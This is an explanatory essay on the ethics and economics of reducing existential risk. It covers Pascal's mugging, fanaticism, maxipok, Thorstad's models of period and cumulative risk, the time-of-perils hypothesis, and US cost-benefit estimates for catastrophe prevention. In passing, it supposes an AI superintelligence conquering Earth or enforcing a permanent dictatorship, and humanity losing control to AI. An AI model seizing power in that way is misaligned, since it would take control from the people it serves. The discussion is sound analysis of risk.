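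A later version replaces the threat with a promise. The mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him, and offers to return tomorrow and use magic to give him 10^18 happy days. Pascal thinks the chance that this is true is 1 in 10^16. His expected gain is a hundred days and he would lose one, so he should hand over the wallet. If he becomes more sceptical and lowers the chance to 1 in 10^20, the mugger can offer 10^22 days, which restores the expected gain to a hundred days. Yudkowsky's point was that a very short expression can name a gigantic number, so the size of a promise can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. For example, "3^^^3" stands for a tower of more than seven trillion threes, each one the exponent of the three below.

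Fanaticism means letting a tiny probability of an enormous gain outweigh any certain ordinary good. In Wilkinson's example, a donor with $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or pay for research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future. Even if the research has only a 1 in 10^100 chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives, it has the higher expected value. Someone who cares about average well-being rather than the total would face the same problem if the research might produce a single life of almost endless bliss.

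Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) connects Pascal's mugging to existential risk. A stranger in a pub asks for a pint and, without invoking magic, appeals to the tiny chance that an everyday act could change humanity's future. If 10^52 lives are at stake and buying the pint has a 1 in 10^40 chance of saving them, the purchase has an expected value of a trillion lives.

Supporters of work on existential risk reply that their case is much less exotic. According to EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, it resembles the case for voting, where one person is very unlikely to decide the result but nobody thinks voters have been swindled. Greaves and MacAskill similarly point to seatbelts, which people wear on journeys where a fatal crash is very unlikely. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees that wearing a seatbelt isn't fanatical, but suggests that people may be following a general policy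 against a fairly large risk, since the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100. Such a policy would not justify any sacrifice for a one in a million chance of a huge reward.

The comparison with voting is fair when the overall danger is substantial and many people are working on it. If there is a one in six chance of catastrophe this century, or even one in a thousand, a government that tries to reduce it is not making a Pascalian bet. But the comparison does not support Bostrom's example of a 10^−20 cut in risk, where even the combined effort would almost certainly achieve nothing.

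### What it costs to avoid fanaticism

Rejecting fanaticism is the obvious response, but a difficult one to defend, as Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. In their example, God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life on your deathbed. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten years that works with a probability of 0.999, then one for 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the reward by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 exchanges, you have a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, so you will almost certainly get no extra life.

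A theory that recommends every exchange is reckless, which is nearly the same as fanatical. A timid theory rejects at least one exchange, which implies that avoiding a tiny loss of probability can be worth giving up an arbitrarily large increase in the reward. The only other option is to reject transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Each ticket could then be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

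One way to be timid is to ignore very small probabilities. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends this by arguing that people live only once. Maximising expected value works well if you can repeat a gamble often enough, but nobody lives long enough to win a 1 in 10^21 gamble by repetition. Wilkinson replies that this may be a good reason for caution about your own life, but that countless people's decisions together determine how well the world goes, so even very unlikely gambles can work out well for the world. This reply holds only if the world is very large. If 8 billion people each took a 1 in 10^100 gamble every day for a billion years, almost certainly nobody would ever win. Wilkinson notes that the universe may contain infinitely many decision-makers, but that is a big assumption to rely on when deciding where to send $2,000.

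Ignoring small probabilities has worse problems. A 50% chance of ten happy years consists of countless slightly different ways those years could go, each with a tiny probability. If you describe the possibilities finely enough, this rule lets you ignore all of them. Barrington (2022) adds in *Deontological decision theory* that people who ignore a possibility become indifferent between a small risk of it and a much smaller one.

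Beckstead and Thomas try to repair the idea by ignoring only the extreme best and worst results of a gamble, except to break ties. Their version does not depend on how finely one describes the possibilities, but it still needs a threshold. If the threshold were 1 in 100,000, a chance just below it of creating 10^80 lives would be no better than a chance just above it of creating a single life.

Another way to be timid is to put a ceiling on value. Suppose ten billion extra years of happy life would bring you very close to the ceiling, and you must choose between two coin flips. In the first, heads gives you ten billion happy years and tails an hour of misery. In the second, heads gives you 10^80 happy years and tails an hour and one second of misery. The ceiling implies that you should choose the first, because the extra second of misery matters more than the extra happy years. A ceiling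 on the value of the whole world also makes the importance of helping people depend on distant events. If enough good things had happened in other galaxies long ago, ending extreme poverty on Earth would matter very little.

Wilkinson therefore accepts fanaticism. One of his arguments concerns the people of the ancient Indus Valley, about whom historians know little. He proves that, given the right kind of uncertainty about how good their lives were, someone who rejects fanaticism must sometimes prefer a long shot to a sure thing. They must do so even though they know that no historical discovery could make the long shot the better choice. He finds this more absurd than fanaticism. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, examines this argument and a related one by Beckstead and Thomas without taking a side.

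But accepting fanaticism also leads to problems. Consider a gamble that offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on for ever. Its expected value is infinite, so whatever prize you won, you should be willing to give it back for another try. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless theories in general rank some gambles above every one of their possible results. Given a few weak assumptions, reckless people must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite good. This is a serious problem for the argument from the size of the future, because a fanatic has no reason to fund pandemic defences or AI safety for the sake of 10^52 lives when positronium might make infinitely many possible.

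Doubts about whether possible people count may not defeat the argument either. Suppose someone sees only a 1% chance that future lives matter in the way Bostrom assumes. If they also weigh moral theories by expected value, the 10^16 lives become 10^14, which is still large enough for the argument to succeed.

Barrett responds to the puzzle in *In Defence of Moderation* by suggesting that theories of decision may fail at extreme probabilities and values, much as a theory of physics can work well for everyday objects but fail at extremely high speeds. People could then use expected value for a 1 in 100 or perhaps a 1 in a million risk, but distrust it at 10^−20. This leaves the boundary unclear, but every proposed alternative has at least one result that almost nobody believes. Longtermism can survive even if we ignore very small probabilities, according to a summary of *Tiny Probabilities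 and the Value of the Far Future*, a paper by the philosopher Petra Kosonen. Much depends on whether the cut-off applies to a single donation or to everyone's combined work, which has a far better chance of making a difference.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

If the far future matters as much as the argument claims, it also matters for choices that seem unrelated to it. Bostrom remarks that saving a billion lives would almost certainly raise or lower total existential risk by enough to outweigh the direct benefit. With 10^16 lives at stake, changing the risk by one in ten million matters as much as saving a billion lives. A change of that size is plausible, because saving that many people would affect economies, wars and research for centuries. For a single life saved with bed nets, a change of only 1 in 10^16 would match the direct benefit.

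Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. Some of our ignorance doesn't affect the decision, because we have no more reason to expect a hidden harm than a hidden benefit. The decision is harder when there are real reasons to expect both. Saving children in Congo might eventually make the country richer, which could pay for better defences against disease but could also bring dangerous technology sooner. If a donor can only say that the net effect on risk lies in a range that includes both good and bad values, the calculation may have no definite answer. On some theories of how to act with such imprecise probabilities, neither nets nor the alternative is then better.

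Work aimed at existential risk faces the same difficulty. Research that makes AI more reliable may also make it more profitable and so speed up the arrival of superintelligence. A reader who commented on Forethought's *Against Maxipok* pointed out that nobody knows whether it is safer to slow AI down or to press on and solve its problems before less careful people build it. Until someone can answer that, we can use the number of future lives to judge how much the choice matters, but not to make it. The difficulty seems less severe for early detection of engineered pathogens, since it is much harder to see how this could make a pandemic more likely.

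A mathematical version of the problem is that the expected value of the future may not exist. With some probability distributions, very large gains and losses are common enough that the average never settles on a number as more cases are added. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that our evidence plausibly supports such a distribution for the value of humanity's future. If so, and if expected value is the only guide, no real choice is ever better than any other. He considers this absurd and concludes that expected value needs a supplement or a replacement.

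### Maxipok and the futures in between

To someone who accepts the first three premises, Bostrom proposes maxipok, the rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for people who want to benefit humanity impartially, and accepts that morality includes other aims. He distinguishes it from "maximin", the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Nobody can remove every risk of extinction, so extinction is the worst possible result of every action. Maximin would therefore have people act as though extinction were coming, which Bostrom finds implausible.

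MacAskill and Assadi share Bostrom's concern for the far future but reject maxipok, because an action can improve the future without affecting the chance of catastrophe. Let P(x) be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if someone takes action x, and K(x) the expected value of the future if they take x and humanity avoids catastrophe. The letter b stands for a baseline in which they waste their time or money. If a future after a catastrophe is worth about zero, the gain from x is

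[P(x) − P(b)] × K(b) + P(x) × [K(x) − K(b)]

The first half is the action's "existential impact", the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is its "trajectory impact", the gain from making the future better if no catastrophe happens.

In their main example, small terrorist groups could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce this century's risk of extinction from such weapons from 1% to 0%. It would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce moral and cultural diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. Suppose the future without this government is worth 100 if humanity survives. The existential impact is 0.01 × 100 = +1, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The world government is a net loss of 4, or about 4% of the future's expected value. Under maxipok, it would still be the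 right choice. With these numbers, the government would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%.

A rule of thumb can be useful despite one counterexample, so MacAskill and Assadi also ask when maxipok would be reliable. They argue that it would be if "Dichotomy" were true. Dichotomy is the claim that the future will almost certainly have either very little value or close to some very high value, and that no action can give it any other value. Trajectory impact would then be negligible. Bostrom himself wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones.

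He also suggested that any civilisation that is good enough might gradually approach the best possible path, much as an object that comes near enough to a planet is captured by its gravity. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care. Richer people might spend more of their wealth on moral causes, but if their moral beliefs were mistaken, they might fill the galaxy with temples to a favourite god.

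The best defence of Dichotomy is probably that the best use of matter and energy may produce a thousand times as much value as almost any other likely use. MacAskill and Assadi neither accept nor reject this claim. A civilisation that found and adopted the best use would have a future worth 1,000, while other civilisations, however pleasant, would have futures worth about 1. Human experience offers some weak evidence for differences this large. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the perceived strength of light, sound and weight rises much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and if pleasure works the same way, such differences are less likely.

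Even if the claim is true, different groups might divide up the universe. If groups that adopt the best use control 30% of the resources, the future is worth about 30% of the maximum, which is neither of the two values that Dichotomy allows. The share could be anything from 0 to 100%, and people alive today might be able to influence it. This reply is strong if power stays divided, but if one group controls everything, as in many accounts of superintelligence, futures could again fall into two clusters.

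Maxipok might also be right if every other kind of change eventually fades. The world government example assumes that the 5% loss is permanent. If it lasted for only a million years of a billion-year future, the average loss would be 0.005%, and preventing a 1% risk of extinction would be worth about 200 times as much as preventing that loss. MacAskill and Assadi think other permanent changes this century are at least as likely as extinction. An AI system enforcing a constitution could keep exact copies of itself and check that its goals never changed, and star systems may be easy enough to defend that the first groups to settle them could keep them indefinitely. Both mechanisms depend on technology that does not yet exist, so this estimate is as speculative as many estimates of extinction risk.

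They also point out that if lesser changes do fade, the right rule would be to prevent the extinction of human-originating civilisation, not existential catastrophe in general. That rule would give little support to work on AI alignment, because machines that replaced humanity would continue a civilisation that people began.

MacAskill and Assadi still consider reducing existential risk important, but they think longtermists should work on a wider set of "grand challenges". These are events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Examples include the rights of digital minds, the division of resources in space and the control of advanced AI. They suggest measures that would leave later generations free to correct mistakes, such as treaties that expire unless countries renew them and a temporary ban on claiming territory in space.

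## How much a reduction in risk is worth

The size of the future matters only if humanity has a fair chance of reaching it. Thorstad therefore argues in *High risk, low reward* that believing existential risk is very high weakens the case for reducing it. If catastrophe threatens in every century, surviving this one mostly means facing the same danger in the next. In an October 2025 interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he compared humanity's position to falling ill in one's nineties instead of one's thirties. A cure is worth having at either age, but the older patient will probably fall ill again soon.

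Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that the value of lives adds up and that people should maximise expected value. He disputes how much future a given reduction in risk would add.

### One safer century

Thorstad starts with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Every century of human life has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk, r, that humanity will die out. A century counts only if humanity survives to the end of it. This century therefore contributes v(1 − r) to the expected value of the future, the next contributes v(1 − r)², and so on. The total is

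v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The whole future is worth 4v, or four centuries like this one, if the risk is 20% a century, and 999v if the risk is 0.1% a century.

Now suppose someone lowers this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival brings this century's value, v, plus a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. The gain is therefore

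fr × v/r = fv

Cutting this century's risk by a given fraction is worth the same whether the risk starts high or low. Halving a risk of 20% adds 10 percentage points to the chance of gaining 5v, and halving a risk of 2% adds one percentage point to the chance of gaining 50v, so both are worth 0.5v. Removing this century's risk completely is worth v, which is an enormous amount of good but is also the most that any reduction can achieve. Lowering the risk by a trillionth of its level is worth a trillionth of v. If 10 billion people live out the century, that is a hundredth of one life, and lifting a few people out of poverty may well do more good.

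The fraction f is a relative reduction. Going from 20% to 10% and going from 2% to 1% are both relative reductions of half, but the first may be much harder to achieve. An absolute reduction is a number of percentage points, and the same absolute reduction is worth less when the risk is higher. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.005v if the risk is 20%, but 0.5v if it is 0.2%. Thorstad acknowledges that a percentage point may be easier to remove when the risk is higher, which would count in pessimists' favour.

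### Growing value and lasting reductions

Later centuries might be better than this one, with more people living longer and happier lives. Thorstad therefore lets the value of each century grow over time. If it grows linearly, the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first, and if it grows quadratically, a hundred times as much. Cubic growth might describe a civilisation that spreads through space in all directions at a constant speed. The table gives the value of lowering this century's risk by 10% of its level.

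| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

Growth makes survival more valuable at every level of risk, but the increase is far larger when the risk is low. With quadratic growth, someone who puts the risk at 0.2% should value the same relative reduction about 11,000 times as highly as someone who puts it at 20%.

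Exponential growth is an exception. At a risk of 20% a century, the future has infinite expected value if each century is worth at least 25% more than the last, which is growth of only about 0.2% a year. Thorstad replies that no exponential growth lasts for ever. If income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would pass 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries. The expected value is infinite only if growth never stops. If value grew by 25% a century for a hundred centuries and then levelled off, the future would be worth about 104v.

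People could also try to lower the risk in later centuries, perhaps by founding institutions that last. In the simple model, removing all risk for the next ten centuries is worth 10v. Permanently lowering a risk of 20% per century by a tenth is worth only five ninths of v, and lowering it by nine tenths is worth 45v. Thorstad doubts that anything founded today could have such an effect over millions of years.

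### Period risk and cumulative risk

The r in these models is a period risk, the chance of catastrophe in one century. The cumulative risk over N centuries is 1 − (1 − r)^N, so a period risk of 1% gives a cumulative risk of 63% over a hundred centuries. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that well-known estimates are large in large part because they assume that people today could control a cumulative risk.

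His main example is Bostrom's claim that lowering existential risk by 10^−8 is worth a hundred million lives. That sum works only if the 10^−8 is an extra chance of living through all ten million centuries that Bostrom imagines. If the risk is the same in every century, even a 10^−8 chance of surviving that long requires

(1 − r)^10,000,000 = 10^−8

which gives r ≈ 1.8 in a million. (Thorstad prints 1.6, but the equation gives 1.8.) This is about 90,000 times lower than Ord's one in six for the coming century. What sounds like a tiny improvement would require near-perfect safety for a billion years, and people alive today can influence only the start of that period.

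The result is very different if someone lowers the risk by 10^−8 in this century only. Bostrom assumes a billion people at a time, so v is a billion lives. If the risk is 20% in every century, surviving this one is worth 5v, so the reduction is worth 10^−8 × 5 billion, or 50 lives.

Keeping the risk low for so long would also take extraordinary cooperation between generations. If one generation runs a one in ten risk, about 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk at all to bring the average down to one in a million. Each would be tempted to leave the effort to its successors, and none could punish the others for doing so.

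### Other dangers and smaller populations

Most work on existential risk addresses one danger at a time and leaves the others in place. Thorstad calls these other dangers the background risk, and uses a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie to show how much it matters. They imagined spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1% of its level. They put the loss from extinction at 10^16 years of life, based on 10 billion people living on Earth for a million years, which assumes that nothing else would kill everyone in that time.

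Thorstad repeated the calculation with a total risk of 20% a century, and then for a programme that lowers the biological risk only in this century. The table shows the cost per year of life saved at three of the threat levels that Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered.

| Biological risk per century | Original estimate | Total risk of 20% | Total risk of 20%, effect on this century only |
|---|---|---|---|
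| 2% | $0.13 | $50 | $250 |
| 1 in 20,000 | $50 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| 1.6 in a million | $1,600 | $625,000 | $3.1 million |

Thorstad roughly estimates from GiveWell's figures that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. With background risk included, biosecurity is more cost-effective than that only if the biological threat is near the top of the range and the programme's effect is permanent. A government that values a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars might still approve some of the other versions. The result also depends heavily on the 20% figure for total risk. If total risk were 1%, the programme in the middle row would cost $50 per year of life saved if its effect lasted and $5,000 if it did not.

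Thorstad also objects to how future population is estimated. Estimates usually multiply the number of people a place could support by the time humanity might live there, whereas demographers ask how many children people will have. Women now have an average of about 2.3 children, down from more than five in 1965, and in most rich countries the figure has been too low to sustain the population for decades. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if the world settled at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even without a catastrophe. The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested 50 million billion. With 25 billion future lives, a 10^−8 cut in the risk of extinction would save 250 lives in expectation.

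Populations might recover if groups that have many children come to make up most of humanity, or if technology makes raising children easier. Thorstad answers that birth rates are falling quickly in those groups too, and that washing machines and disposable nappies did not stop the decline. These are good reasons to doubt that humanity will fill every habitable place, but weaker support for a forecast of permanent decline, which projects the habits of a few generations over many centuries.

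Even for a civilisation that spreads through space, the value of preventing extinction depends on the speed of settlement. In a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, people begin to settle the stars within a thousand years and expand at a tenth of the speed of light. A million dollars spent on preventing extinction then does more good than a million spent on global health if the risk of extinction is below about 1.3% a century. Thorstad supposes instead that each new colony needs a thousand years to fill up before its people move on. The risk then has to be below about 0.15% a century for spending on preventing extinction to do more good.

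### The time of perils

The results so far assume that risk never changes much. Pessimists can escape them by adopting the time of perils hypothesis, on which today's high risk will soon give way to lasting safety. Suppose the risk is 20% in this century and the next, then 0.01% in every century after that. The safe period, once reached, is worth v × 0.9999/0.0001, or 9,999v. Lowering this century's risk by a tenth adds two percentage points to the chance of surviving it, and humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving the second dangerous century. The gain from reaching the safe period is

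0.02 × 0.8 × 9,999v ≈ 160v

The gain within the dangerous period adds only about 0.04v. The same reduction was worth 0.1v in the simple model, so it is 1,600 times as valuable under the hypothesis.

In general, if the dangerous period lasts N centuries and the safe period is worth S, the gain is

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × S

The second part shrinks quickly as N grows. Thorstad gives these values for a 10% relative reduction when the risk during the dangerous period is 20% per century.

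| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

Reducing existential risk now is worth a lot only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend a great deal on staying alive. The second is almost certain to die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

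A short time of perils also restores the ordinary view that a bigger danger deserves more attention. If the risk in each of two dangerous centuries is 2% instead of 20%, the same relative reduction is worth about 20v, not 160v. Pessimism about the present therefore strengthens the case for reducing existential risk, but only when combined with great optimism about later centuries.

The safety also has to last. If the risk fell to zero for ten centuries and then returned to 20%, the future after the initial danger would be worth only 14v, and lowering today's risk by a tenth would be worth about 0.26v.

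### What could make later centuries safe

A fall from 20% to 0.01% is a 2,000-fold reduction. Ord puts the risk from natural causes at about one in 10,000 over the next century, so a total of 0.01% would require the risk from technology to be almost zero. Yet those who think risk is high now usually point to the powerful technologies people have invented, and people will presumably invent more powerful ones. Anyone who expects risk to fall has to explain why this trend will reverse.

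The astronomer Carl Sagan, who coined the phrase "time of perils", hoped that humanity's wisdom would catch up with its power. Ord similarly hopes that humanity will become more prudent, patient and united. Thorstad finds these hopes too vague to support such a large fall in risk. A country with 5% of the world's people has 5% of the world's reason to prevent human extinction, so uniting it with all the others would make its reason to act at most twenty times as strong.

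Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that as people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In his economic model, risk is proportional to C^ε/H^β, where C is the output of consumer goods, H is the output of safety, and ε and β are positive constants. If both constants are 1, doubling consumption while quadrupling safety halves the risk. Under some conditions, risk rises for a time and then falls towards zero.

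Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he doubts that consumption makes engineered pathogens or AI dangerous. The danger comes from technology, and safety work can also produce dangerous technology. For example, a system for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also push one towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also requires the world to spend the ideal amount on safety, but pessimists say it spends far too little.

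Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but these are a small part of the risk that worries pessimists. A superintelligence that had conquered Earth could probably defeat a colony on Mars too. Settlements many light years apart would be much safer, but Thorstad thinks they are many millennia away, and the benefit of reducing risk now almost disappears if the danger lasts fifty centuries. *Duration of the time of perils*, an encyclopedia entry, quotes a more specific list of protections from the researcher Carl Shulman, who thinks the risk could approach zero within a few centuries. For example, cheap sensors, barriers and sterilisation could stop engineered diseases, and advanced technology could protect neutral countries from a nuclear winter. These measures address known dangers, but not weapons that nobody has thought of yet.

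The most popular answer is a well-governed superintelligence, which could keep the peace and design defences faster than anyone could design threats. Thorstad set this possibility aside in *High risk, low reward* because it raised too many questions for one paper. In his Into AI Safety interview, he said that anyone who credits AI with such powers has to explain where they will come from, and that the explanation is a singularity story of the kind he has argued against.

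If he is right about the connection, the case for prioritising existential risk depends partly on the singularity, even for people who worry mainly about germs or nuclear weapons. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is possible has one less danger to fear, but also loses the main reason to expect lasting safety. Ordinary research could produce a superintelligence without an intelligence explosion, which weakens the connection. But if that took twenty centuries, at a 20% risk per century, the 160v in the example would shrink to 3v.

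A superintelligence would also have to remain powerful and benign. Matthew Rendall, who defends longtermism against Thorstad in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, accepts that some danger might persist unless such a system gained a permanent advantage over all its competitors. But a system with that much power could enforce a permanent dictatorship.

Rendall still thinks that much of the danger from AI is of a different kind from that of nuclear weapons. A nuclear arsenal is dangerous for as long as it exists, while the arrival of superintelligence may be a "transition risk" that humanity faces only once. If the whole 20% risk this century came from one such transition, and the risk in each later century were 0.01%, lowering this century's risk by a tenth would be worth 200v. Replying to a similar suggestion that risk might decline gradually, Thorstad asked why anyone should expect a decline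 if technology drives risk and keeps advancing rapidly.

### How much confidence the reply needs

Thorstad gives reasons to doubt the time of perils, but his opponents do not need to be confident of it. Rendall assigns a probability of 5% or 10% to something ensuring humanity's long-term survival. If someone gives the version worth 160v a credence of 5% and otherwise accepts the simple model, lowering this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 0.05 × 160v + 0.95 × 0.1v, or 8.1v, which is 81 times the simple model's answer.

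A commenter asked why the figure should be 5% rather than 0.5% or 50%. Rendall called it a subjective judgement but said he was fairly confident that 0.5% would be too low. At 0.5% the answer would be about 0.9v, so the argument would be weaker but still hold.

Uncertainty about the later risk also favours Rendall's side. Suppose that after two dangerous centuries the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. The reduction is worth 1.6v in the first case and 160v in the second, and a donor should average these values, which gives about 81v. Averaging the risks instead gives about 0.5%, at which the reduction is worth only 3.2v. Even if continued danger is likely, a fair chance of a very long future keeps the expected value high.

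These differences change how effective extinction research must be for a donor to choose it over bed nets. A million dollars spent on nets saves about 180 lives. If v is 10 billion lives and the risk is 20%, research costing the same would have to lower this century's risk by about 1 in 280 million to do equally well in the simple model. With a 5% credence in the time of perils, a reduction of 1 in 22 billion would be enough. With Bostrom's 10^16 lives, the figure was 1 in 55 trillion. Thorstad's model therefore doesn't show that nets are the better purchase, but the donor can no longer assume that research is better however little it achieves, and needs evidence about what the money does.

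In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) tries to restore that assurance. The blogger supposes a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable and a 10% chance that nothing else kills humanity first. Together these make preventing a catastrophe a hundred times less valuable than it would be if safety were certain to follow. A 1% chance that people will try to fill the universe with happy lives divides the value by another hundred. But dividing by ten thousand hardly matters if the calculation begins with 10^52 possible lives.

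Only some of these arguments depend on very small probabilities. A 5% credence in lasting safety is not small, and neither is a cut in risk of two percentage points by a large international programme. Bentham's Bulldog, however, multiplies a 0.01% chance that the figure of 10^52 is right by a reduction in risk of 10^−20. The post also relies on a one in a trillion chance that the number of happy minds could grow exponentially, and on the possibility of infinite value, combined with an explicit assumption of fanaticism. One commenter objected that if any chance of an infinite reward makes an action infinitely valuable, then every action is infinitely valuable, because every action carries some such chance.

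Without these extreme possibilities, reducing the estimated value by a few orders of magnitude can change the decision. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that such a reduction might reasonably dissuade someone who starts from 10^20 lives and has other doubts about longtermism. Thorstad is writing a book that combines many moderate objections of this kind, none of which has to defeat longtermism on its own. In the donor's calculation, for instance, the 5% credence in lasting safety made survival about 80 times as valuable as in the simple model. Nearly all of that gain would disappear if the safe centuries held only a hundredth as many people.

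## The case based on people alive today

Preventing extinction can be worthwhile even if future lives have no value. A one in a thousand chance of killing 8 billion people is 8 million expected deaths, about 120 times as many as GiveWell expects its $276 million grant for Congo to avert. Governments add up small risks to many people when they decide whether to pay for safer roads or cleaner air. The same method applies to pandemics and AI if the risk is much more than tiny and spending can reduce it.

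### What a government would pay

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to the United States. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17%, or 1.85% per decade. At that rate, the average American would have roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

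Some of these inputs may be too high. Ord's 10% for AI includes outcomes in which people permanently lose control of their future but stay alive. The nuclear figure is based on the assumption that a full-scale war would kill 5 billion people, mostly through famine, and Shulman himself thinks famine on that scale is less likely than some models suggest. But Ord's 3% leaves out pandemics that would kill billions without ruining humanity's future.

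Economists use the value of a statistical life to compare lives with dollars. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one death on average. Agencies estimate this value from surveys or from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

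Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year programme costing less than $400 billion. Most of the money would go to pandemic preparedness, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment and a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens. Nuclear safety and AI safety would each get up to $10 billion. They think the programme would lower the chance of a global catastrophe that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving about 180,000 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion would go to Americans already alive. The benefits therefore exceed the costs even on cautious assumptions. If the programme lowers the risk by 0.5 points, which they consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the costs, using their main estimate of the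 value of a life and a 3% discount rate.

The weakest number is the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which is a judgement about what the programme would achieve. On the cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 points. That is a small part of a 1.85% risk, but if the true risk were 0.1% per decade, the programme would have to remove more than 60% of it to break even.

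The case for the pandemic measures is firmer and doesn't require an estimate of extinction risk. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad happens about once a century, lowering the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures would cost.

Governments do not always act as though lives were worth millions of dollars. In *I think we will be ok*, Gans reports that the economist Judy Chevalier inferred a value of about $750,000 per life from what society spends on asteroid defence. At that value, the cautious version of the programme would be worth only about $69 billion. But low spending on asteroid defence may just mean that governments neglect rare dangers, which is Shulman and Thornley's complaint.

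A programme that makes sense for a government can still be a poor use of a donor's money. Cutting the chance of losing 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. Bed nets save a life for about $5,500. But parts of the programme might do much better than the average. The $10 billion for AI safety would match bed nets' cost per life saved if it lowered the decade's risk by about 0.04 points.

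### What longtermism adds

Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermism should have only a limited role in government policy. If losing future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, governments should make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. They might, for instance, cut pensions and medical care or pay people to live in sealed underground colonies, and voters would not tolerate this for long. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis limits how much governments should spend, because on the cautious assumptions removing the entire 1.85% risk would be worth about $12 trillion to the United States.

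They also expect the smaller programme to achieve most of what longtermists want, because the best measures pass both tests and later ones reduce risk by less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research that halves the first chance would cut the total risk by half a percentage point. If a detection network has already halved the second chance, the same research would cut it by only a quarter of a percentage point.

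Refuges in which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation are an exception, because they would save few people now alive. Shulman and Thornley would fund them only as far as citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. An average of $5 per American per year would provide $1.65 billion. Longtermists could try to persuade people to give more, but should not push governments beyond what citizens will support.

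Fear of extinction might make people less willing to pay to prevent it. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that someone who expects a catastrophe has a reason to consume before it happens, and so has less incentive to invest in preventing it.

### Jones's model of AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from COVID-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

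In the model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for about ten years, after which an AI catastrophe either kills everyone or does not happen. The best division satisfies

safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones expresses the value of life in years of consumption, so $10 million is about 180 years at $56,000 a year. An effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1% then give 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

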